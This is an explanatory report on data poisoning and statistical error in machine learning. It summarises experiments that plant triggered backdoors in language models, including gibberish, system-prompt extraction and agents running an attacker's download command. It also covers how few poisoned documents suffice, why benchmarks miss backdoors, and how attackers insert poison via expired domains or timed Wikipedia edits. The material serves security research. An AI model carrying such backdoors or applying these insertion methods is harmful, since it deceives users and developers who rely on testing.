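# How poisoned data and statistical errors cause widespread harm in deployed machine-learning systems

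## How learning systems are trained and where their errors enter

In machine learning, a program takes its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Email filters, credit scoring, readers of medical scans and chatbots all work this way. Even when the code runs exactly as intended, the results can be wrong because the examples were false, too few, or unlike the cases that come up later. An attacker can cause errors deliberately by adding or changing training examples, which is called data poisoning. Errors can also come from ordinary statistical error or from a shortcut in the arithmetic. Companies usually train a system once and then serve the same copy to everybody, so a single fault can reach a very large number of people.

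### Models, loss and testing

A *model* is a function that takes an input, such as the text of an email, and returns an output, such as "spam". Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. The straight line y = ax + b is a model with two parameters, a and b. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, can have billions. Most of them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers.

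Training needs a *loss function*, a rule that scores how far an output is from the right answer. For a model that predicts numbers, the loss is usually the squared difference, so a prediction of 7 when the true value is 10 has a loss of 9. A training program then searches for parameter values that minimize the average loss over the training examples. In the basic form of the most common method, stochastic gradient descent, the program picks an example at random, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, and repeats the process with another. Any example in the training set can change the parameters slightly, even if it is false.

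Developers want a model with a low *expected loss*, which is its average loss over all the cases it will meet in use. Nobody can compute that in advance, so they estimate it by holding back part of their data and testing the trained model on it. A model that does very well on its training examples but badly on the held-out ones has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidents of the sample. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that if the held-out score is satisfactory, the user normally assumes the model will do as well on other data and deploys it. This assumption is reasonable only if the held-out examples are uncorrupted and resemble the ones to come.

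### The life of a language model

A language model predicts text. Most companies keep their training methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process.

The Olmo team took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, up to the end of 2024. They contained 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. About two thirds of those were exact copies of one another, and 9.7 billion documents remained after the team also removed near-copies and repeated passages. Where several pages differed only slightly, the pipeline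 kept the one crawled most recently. Other developers' pipelines are similar. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes one that went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by deleting exact copies, and then to 39.1 billion by applying a blocklist.

No human staff could read billions of pages, so software also rates their quality. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to give high scores to pages that resemble a reference set of explanations, instructions and chatbot conversations, and low scores to pages that resemble ordinary web text. In one example, the pipeline drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. Because this kind of score measures resemblance, a false page written in the style of a helpful explanation may well score highly. Some pipelines also try to assess accuracy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a language model that grades every document on factual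 accuracy, among other things, though this helps only to the extent that the grading model's information is accurate.

Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the computing. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a passage. The loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Developers often report the result as *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictions are on average no better than a random guess among ten equally likely tokens. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, about three quarters of them from web pages. It then trained on a further 100 billion, chosen mainly to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and on a shorter stretch of long documents.

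A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant until post-training turns it into one. Developers train the model further on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. At most companies, the model also learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training. This stage uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. For the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 days for all earlier training. Because post-training shapes much of what users notice, a fault in its data can have a large effect even though the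 dataset is relatively small.

Developers test models throughout this process. The Olmo team used a suite of 43 tasks to choose between data mixes and held out four other benchmarks, because a developer who keeps picking whatever scores best on a test will eventually overfit to it.

Then the company puts the model on its servers. People use a larger system built around it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding code a harness. It assembles the prompt, calls outside tools and processes the answers. One common arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the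 prompt for the model to use in its answer. This keeps answers current without retraining, but it also means that a false page can affect an answer soon after somebody posts it. Planting such a page where a system will retrieve it is called *retrieval poisoning*, and it doesn't change the model itself.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Even with honest data a trained model usually falls short of the best possible one. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the shortfall into parts by comparing four predictors:

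- A, the best predictor of any kind for the task
- B, the best one within the family of models the developer has chosen, for instance all straight lines
- C, the member of that family with the lowest average loss on the training examples
- D, the one that the training program returns, which may differ from C because the program stopped early

Write R for expected loss. Then the excess error is

R(D) − R(A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [R(C) − R(B)] + [R(D) − R(C)]

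The first term is the *approximation error*, which remains because no model of the chosen kind can match the true pattern. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from learning from a finite sample. The third is the *optimisation error*, which comes from an incomplete search. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random choice of training set and write the sum as E = Eapp + Eest + Eopt.

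Suppose, for example, that the true relation is y = x² and the developer fits a straight line. The deployed system receives inputs spread evenly between 0 and 6, but the ten training points happen to lie at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5, with none between 5 and 6.

| Line | Where it comes from | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| y = 6x − 6 | the best straight line there is | 7.2 |
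| y = 5.5x − 5.5 | the best fit to the ten points | 8.95 |
| y = 5x − 5 | a fit that stopped early | 14.2 |

The curve itself would have no error, so for this sample the approximation error is 7.2, the estimation error 1.75 and the optimisation error 5.25. The best-fitting line has an average squared error of only 3.3 on the ten training points, which is why a model should not be judged by its training loss. Training on a million points spread over the whole range would remove nearly all of the estimation error but none of the approximation error.

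Developers trade these terms against each other. A richer family of models lowers the approximation error but typically raises the estimation error, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in a sample. A thorough search for the best-fitting model is worthwhile when data are scarce, but when computing time is the limit, Bottou and Bousquet show that a rough search over more examples can beat an exact search over fewer. The split into these terms is arithmetic, so it holds for any model. Their results on how fast the errors shrink assume models that are linear in their parameters, which neural networks are not, so those rates are at best a guide for a language model.

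### Where the assumption breaks

The usual theory of estimation error assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same population of cases that the model will be used on. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes this assumption in its opening definitions, where the examples come from "an unknown, but fixed distribution". Held-out testing relies on the same assumption.

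Poisoning corrupts the training data. If an attacker changes one of the ten training points so that the value at x = 5 is 0 instead of 25, the best-fitting line becomes roughly y = 2.8x − 0.5, and its average squared error in use rises from 8.95 to about 56. This damage could be counted as estimation error, but collecting more data, which usually reduces estimation error, will not help if the attacker keeps corrupting a tenth of it in the same way. The share of training data that is poisoned, here one tenth, is called the *poison rate*. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the poison rate.

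*Distribution shift* occurs when the cases a system handles in use differ from its training data, even if that data is accurate. At x = 12, the line fitted to the ten clean points gives 60.5, but the curve's value is 144. No test on held-out points between 0 and 6 would have revealed this error.

*Numerical error* comes from rounding or from a faster, inexact calculation, and it can arise after training. If the program that runs the line stores the slope as 5 rather than 5.5, it returns 24.5 at x = 6 instead of 27.5. Companies that serve language models also round parameters to save memory and time.

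In public debate, people use "approximation error" loosely for several of these, including a small sample, a rounded parameter, a chatbot's false answer, and sometimes even the effects of bad data. Strictly, it means only the 7.2 in the example. The loose usage does some harm because the remedies differ. A more flexible model can reduce approximation error, but it won't fix poisoned data and may even make some poisoning easier to hide.

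### Attack and accident

A *backdoor* is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, pattern or circumstance, called the *trigger*. In a well-known demonstration, researchers built a classifier of American street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limits only when a particular sticker was on them. Cinà and colleagues point out that such an attack needs a model flexible enough to learn both the original task and the backdoor. The two-parameter line is not flexible enough, because one poisoned point moves the whole line and anyone checking it can see the change.

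*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts failures by whether someone intended them. In an *intentional failure*, such as poisoning or a backdoor, an adversary is trying to subvert the system. In an *unintentional failure*, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" with no adversary involved. Unintentional failures include incomplete testing, where nobody tried the system under realistic conditions, and distribution shift. In one example of distribution shift, software agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation had trouble after testers moved the lava slightly.

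Users often cannot tell whether an error comes from poisoned data or an ordinary mistake, though the distinction is clear in principle. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company whose spam filter has begun to catch a supplier's promotional emails. The filter may simply have made a mistake, or a competitor may have flooded the company with spam that mentioned the supplier's name until the filter learned to treat the name as a sign of spam. The company would see the same result in either case, and the filter's parameters could also be much the same.

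Poisoning does not require a break-in that would show up in a security log. Siva Kumar and colleagues class it as an attack that violates no technical access rule. Their example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements in 2016 from Twitter users who needed only an account to corrupt it. Backdoors are even harder to detect, because the model performs well on most inputs, including those a buyer has held back to test it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, that the trigger that activates a backdoor must be rare in normal operation for the attack to work, so ordinary tests will seldom contain it. To tell sabotage from accidental error, an investigator generally needs the training data and some record of who supplied it.

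Researchers have largely studied the two kinds of failure separately. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their scope. Incident reports cover both. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on a database of real cases. CSET's key takeaways from the study list three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse and cyberattacks) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight and harm from integration). CSET concludes that no single approach to prevention will address them all.

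## How poisoned training examples change a model

An attacker who tampers with training data may want to make a model worse at everything, plant a false claim, or install a backdoor. General degradation affects every user a little. A planted claim, such as that one vaccine has fewer side effects than another, affects anyone who asks about that subject, while a backdoor affects nobody until its trigger appears in the input. These aims require very different amounts of poisoned data, and a finding about one often does not apply to the others.

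### The contaminated mixture

Call the distribution of honest examples P, the distribution of the attacker's examples Q, and the poison rate e. A training program that picks examples at random from the poisoned collection is in effect drawing from the mixture

(1 − e)P + eQ

The average loss weights honest and poisoned examples by their shares of the training data, so training produces a compromise between fitting the two. The attacker chooses Q to move that compromise as far as possible from the model that the honest examples alone would produce.

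The simplest case is a model with one parameter, an estimate of a mean. Suppose the true mean is 50 and an attacker sets 1% of the points to 60. The estimate becomes 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 60 = 50.1, a shift of 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. Doubling the poison to 2% doubles the shift to 0.2 and quadruples the added squared error to 0.04.

Collecting more data at the same poison rate reduces only the error from chance. If the clean measurements have a variance of 1, the squared error from chance is about 1/n for the mean of n points, or 0.01 for a hundred points and 0.000001 for a million. The squared error from the attack stays at 0.01. The error also grows with the poisoned points' distance. If the same 1% lay 1,000 units away, the estimate would move by 10.

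### General degradation

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that, for a large class of problems, damage is normally proportional to e², where e is the amount of poison. The proof assumes that the losses on honest and poisoned data are smooth (strictly, that a power series describes them near the optimum), that the honest loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum, and that the test score is also best there. A small amount of poison then shifts the parameters in proportion to e. Because the honest loss is flat at its minimum, this shift raises it only in proportion to e².

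In symbols, let H be the curvature of the honest training loss, G the curvature of the test loss, and g the slope of the poisoned loss minus the slope of the honest loss, all taken at the honest optimum. Then for small e

shift ≈ −e H⁻¹g

damage ≈ ½ e² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

For the mean, H and G are both 2 and g is −20, which again gives a shift of 0.1 and damage of 0.01.

If language models followed this rule, small amounts of poison would do almost no general harm, since a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. To see whether they do, the team pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters at several poison rates, each with a clean twin that had the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. The poison consisted of invented conversations in which a trigger led to gibberish or to a sudden switch into French. The team then measured perplexity on clean text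 only and recorded the relative increase,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean twin) − 1

Δ approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·eᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a. Both C and a drifted during training. When the models reached their planned token budgets, both values were higher for larger models, so we can't judge from either number alone whether size makes a model more sensitive.

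Given the proof, an exponent like this means that one of the smoothness assumptions fails. Halder and colleagues propose that the cause is heavy tails, meaning that rare and extreme examples carry a good part of the useful information. Estimating a mean shows how this could work. Suppose that honest values exceed u with probability 1/u² (for u above 1), and that every value is clipped to lie between −t and t to limit the pull of extreme points. Clipping loses about 1/t of the true mean. An attacker who controls a fraction e of the data and puts all of it at −t pulls the estimate down by roughly another et. Raising t therefore preserves more honest information but gives the poison more pull. The total error is smallest at t = 1/√e, where it is 2√e. With 1% poison, the best limit is 10, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. In general, the squared error is 4e, so the damage is proportional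 to e instead of e².

The exponent depends on how heavy the tails are. If the clipping error shrinks as t^(−β) and the poison's effect grows as t^γ, the exponent is a = 2β/(β + γ). It approaches 2 only when β is very large, which means the tails are thin.

Developers don't clip their training text in this way, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training has a similar effect. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat, so any finite training run leaves the flattest directions only partly learned. They measured the curvature in one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail that this explanation requires. But they call the link to language models a modelling hypothesis, and it also depends on training stopping near the point where the two kinds of error balance. The power law itself is better supported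 than its explanation, but it comes from higher poison rates than those in most attack research, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Planting a false belief

A narrow attack needs much less poison. Under the mixture formula, a model's answers about a drug should depend on the share of poison in the text about that drug, not in the whole collection. If one honest document in 100,000 discusses the drug and the attacker adds an equal number of false ones, poison makes up only about 0.001% of the collection, but half of what the model can learn about the drug is false.

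The first experiments on pretraining were small by today's standards. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with clean post-training. One of their four attacks had no trigger and repeated false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, and one-sided product recommendations, with 50 pairs of each kind. The team tested whether the chatbot gave a higher probability to the planted answer or to its rival on questions held out from the poison, and the bias was still measurable after post-training.

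In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into The Pile, a popular public training dataset, and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. The company AMPLYFI gives the amount as 0.001% of the training data in its article about the study, *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs* (2025). Most of the medical material in The Pile comes from PubMed, the archive of biomedical research. A supplementary chart to the paper shows that, of the medical concepts the team counted, terms to do with depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and names of particular medications were among the rarest. If an attack's success depends on the share of text on a topic that is false, those medications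 would take less false text to poison than more common topics. The physician Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for other doctors, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a completion favouring the target company than to the same completion with the names swapped. A clean model of 1.3 billion parameters preferred the target 52.5% of the time. With 0.1% poison the figure rose to 71.5%, and with 0.001% it was still 63.7%, so a hundredth of the poison produced more than half of the effect. These results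 are for pretrained models, and most of the bias disappeared in post-training.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

The other three attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried were backdoors. When the trigger appeared in a prompt, the chatbot was supposed to produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after post-training, and it also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%. The backdoor for repeating private instructions extracted them more effectively than a known hand-written method. The backdoor for harmful requests did not last through post-training, although the trigger still disturbed the output.

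All of these models had the same 100 billion tokens of training data, so the experiment could not show whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned documents was responsible. The difference matters for large models because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data would have to place ten billion tokens of poison in a training set of ten trillion, which few people could do. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set offers no protection.

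In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained each version three times from different random starting points,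 for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a more than twentyfold drop that had little effect on the outcome. The backdoors also became effective at similar points in training, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

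The pattern also held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught this behaviour. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, but leaves this for further work.

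The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Other training choices mattered more, and in the smallest of these datasets, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, moved the number required from 20 to 90.

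Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive a realistic post-training process, and some of their results suggest they might not. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. To simulate safety training, the team trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

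### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in one can cause harmful actions as well as bad answers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could produce a harmful action after clean post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison, then gave them clean post-training that ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoored action was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

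The team compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was a set of ordinary-looking file paths that could occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so a user's own request might set off the trigger.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path, success in 32 attempts | Rare string, success in 32 attempts |
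|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The team chose this measure because an attacker gets many chances and needs only one. Per attempt, the success rates at 4 billion parameters were 50.9% for the file paths and 1.8% for the rare string. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance, the rare string would have succeeded at least once on around 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, which means that the successes were concentrated on a minority of especially susceptible prompts. Results also differed a lot between training runs that varied only in their random seed. At 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs for the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

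The poisoning clearly created a backdoor. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger, and the finished poisoned models produced it on at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than just memorising particular strings.

The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some examples imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the action, as in earlier research, while others stated the link between trigger and action as a fact in ordinary prose. The figures above are for the prose examples. Imitated conversations achieved only 3.2% for the file paths and 0.0% for the rare string at 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a belief.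 If so, a filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the more effective attack.

### Count or poison rate

General degradation depends on the poison rate. In the example of the mean, ten poisoned points among a thousand move the estimate a hundred times as far as ten among a hundred thousand. Several authors have overgeneralized the finding about 250 documents. For example, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, states that the effectiveness of poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples and not on the poison rate.

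A backdoor is different because honest text hardly ever contains the trigger. Nearly all documents that contain it are poisoned, whatever the overall poison rate, and more clean text adds almost no counterexamples. This is probably the main reason dilution does so little, though a model also has to be flexible enough to treat the trigger as a special case. Similarly, in Halder and colleagues' solvable model, the poison is diluted if clean examples are plentiful in every direction, but a single poisoned example can dominate a direction that has only a few clean ones.

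Planted preferences might depend on the poison rate, because a larger collection contains more honest text about Boeing and Airbus. Results from Graf and colleagues can be used to test this. Their training sets had about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison can be calculated from the model size and the poison rate.

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the target after pretraining |
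|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The poison rates within each pair differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts are nearly the same. So the number of poisoned examples again predicts the shift better than their rate does, at least for small models and before post-training. Perhaps ordinary web text seldom answers the exact kind of question that the poisoned examples answered, in which case there was little clean text to counteract them.

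The agent experiment is less of a counterexample than it first appears, because it is fairer to compare amounts of poison by tokens than by documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0.0% in all five runs. But their documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held some 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

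| Experiment | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 420,000 | reliable gibberish at the end of pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | 0.001% | 1 million | gibberish persists after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% in 32 attempts after post-training |
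| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% in 32 attempts after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 0.1% | 100 million | 10.5% in 32 attempts after post-training |

The agent backdoor was barely present with about as much poison as in the 250-document experiment. The 1.4% in the table comes to 0.07% per attempt. Post-training can't fully explain this, because the gibberish backdoor survived it with a tenth of the poison that gave the agent backdoor 0.8%. A backdoor that produces a specific command in the middle of an unrelated task seems much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents also went through reinforcement learning, which the chatbots did not.

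It is harder to say whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents at all. In the main runs, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose together. A few extra runs gave each model size a different amount of training data and used 50,000 poisoned documents, or about 10 million tokens, for the rare-string trigger. The backdoor succeeded 0.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, a pattern that neither the number nor the share explains on its own. The 20.8% is also about five times the average for models of the same size trained with ten times as much poison. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and differences between runs probably explain much of the variation.

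The count rule has good support for simple triggered behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and some support for planted preferences before post-training. This evidence does not establish 250 documents as a constant for every kind of attack.

### Larger models

Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were more vulnerable to both types of trigger. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar finding, that backdoors researchers added by fine-tuning lasted better in larger models.

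Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted preferences. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the shift it had acquired in pretraining with 0.1% poison (7.4 points out of 18.6). The model with 1.3 billion parameters kept 14% (2.6 out of 19.0), and the one with 709 million kept only 4%. The larger models kept less even though, at a fixed poison rate, the largest had trained on about twenty times as much poison as the smallest.

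The two experiments don't really contradict each other, because they differ in so many ways. Hu and colleagues trained every model size on the same amount of text, so their smallest model had far more training per parameter than their largest. Graf and colleagues used more text for larger models. The ranges of model sizes barely overlap, and one team counted commands over 32 attempts while the other compared probabilities on 60 held-out questions.

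The kind of fault may matter most. A planted preference affects answers to ordinary questions, and post-training consists largely of ordinary questions with good answers. If larger models learn more from each example, they may also unlearn more of a preference during fine-tuning. They would still keep a backdoor, because clean post-training data never contains its trigger. This conjecture would reconcile the two findings, but testing it would require planting both kinds of fault in the same set of models.

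The results on gibberish fall between these, since model size made little difference. A larger model trained on proportionally more data needed about the same number of poisoned documents as a small one. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training sets draw on more sources where an attacker could insert those documents. That conclusion also depends on how text gets into a training set and how much of it the filters remove.

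### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

A standard test estimates average performance, and a rare trigger has almost no effect on an average. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the model always misbehaves when it does. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. If it did, the measured error rate would rise by a hundredth of a percentage point, which would look like noise.

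Testing the model on a held-out part of the poisoned training data is no better. That part would contain poison at the same tiny rate, and a backdoored model would score higher than a clean one on the poisoned documents, because the correct prediction there is the attacker's text.

The experiments confirm that poisoned models look normal. When the trigger was absent, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the perplexity of models poisoned to produce gibberish from that of clean ones. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor left Pythia's accuracy within one percentage point of the clean model's on all eight benchmarks they tried. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On command-line tasks after post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of the command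 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one.

Even a tester who knows the trigger can miss a backdoor by testing too early. With the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining and on 13.1% after the first stage of post-training. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands, so the backdoor had little chance to appear. A company that tested a pretrained model before building an agent on it could easily have judged it safe.

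Planted beliefs are less well hidden, since anyone can ask about the subject. But a benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a false claim about one drug may affect none of them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide to using language models in medicine, cites a poisoning study in which models corrupted with medical misinformation could still do well on common benchmarks. The guide concludes that benchmark scores should not be the main signal of safety.

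### What is unknown about frontier-size models

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Today's leading models are far larger, and even the fully documented Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In a training set of that size, the 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for the 13-billion-parameter model would make up about 0.000007%, less than a twentieth of the lowest poison rate Souly and colleagues tested. The number of poisoned examples needed might stay constant up to that scale, but none of the experiments shows that it does.

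The effect of longer training is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues trained half of their models on about 20 tokens per parameter and none on more than about 40, whereas Olmo 3 was trained on well over 100. Longer training might gradually weaken a backdoor, as further clean training did in Pythia, or it might keep exposing the model to new poison if the attacker's documents are spread throughout the dataset. Developers also now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and its effect on poison is unknown, as Hu and colleagues note. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because success rose with model size in their main experiments without levelling off, but they are extrapolating from three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

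The experiments also planted simple behaviours, such as gibberish, a change of language or one fixed command. A more dangerous backdoor might make a coding agent insert a different subtle flaw into each program it works on. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such adaptable behaviour, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. The weak results for the agent backdoor at low poison rates suggest that more are needed, but a larger model might learn such behaviour from fewer examples.

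## How poison reaches training data and live answers

The pretraining experiments began with poison already in the training set. Hu and colleagues, for example, assumed that the attacker's documents were at random positions in the data. Outside a laboratory, someone has to get those documents into the training set. A false web page can affect a chatbot's answers by two routes.

In training-data poisoning, the page has to get through crawling and filtering before a developer trains a model on it. Months may pass before the text influences an answer, and the influence lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Retrieval poisoning can work within hours, and its effect normally ends once the page drops out of the search results. Users see the same false answer either way, and news reports often say a model has learned text that the system only looked up.

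### Expired domains and timed edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker had access to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could get that access.

Their first attack exploits the fact that many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Datasets are shared this way because storing and redistributing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. When the owner of a listed domain lets the registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

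To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions. An image classifier trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time.

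The other attack targets Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will seldom reach a training set. But developers train on periodic snapshots, and the software that made them copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could make an edit shortly before an article was copied, and the snapshot would keep it even after an editor removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues used old edit records, rather than changing any articles, and conservatively estimated that 6.5% of edits timed this way would have entered the English snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

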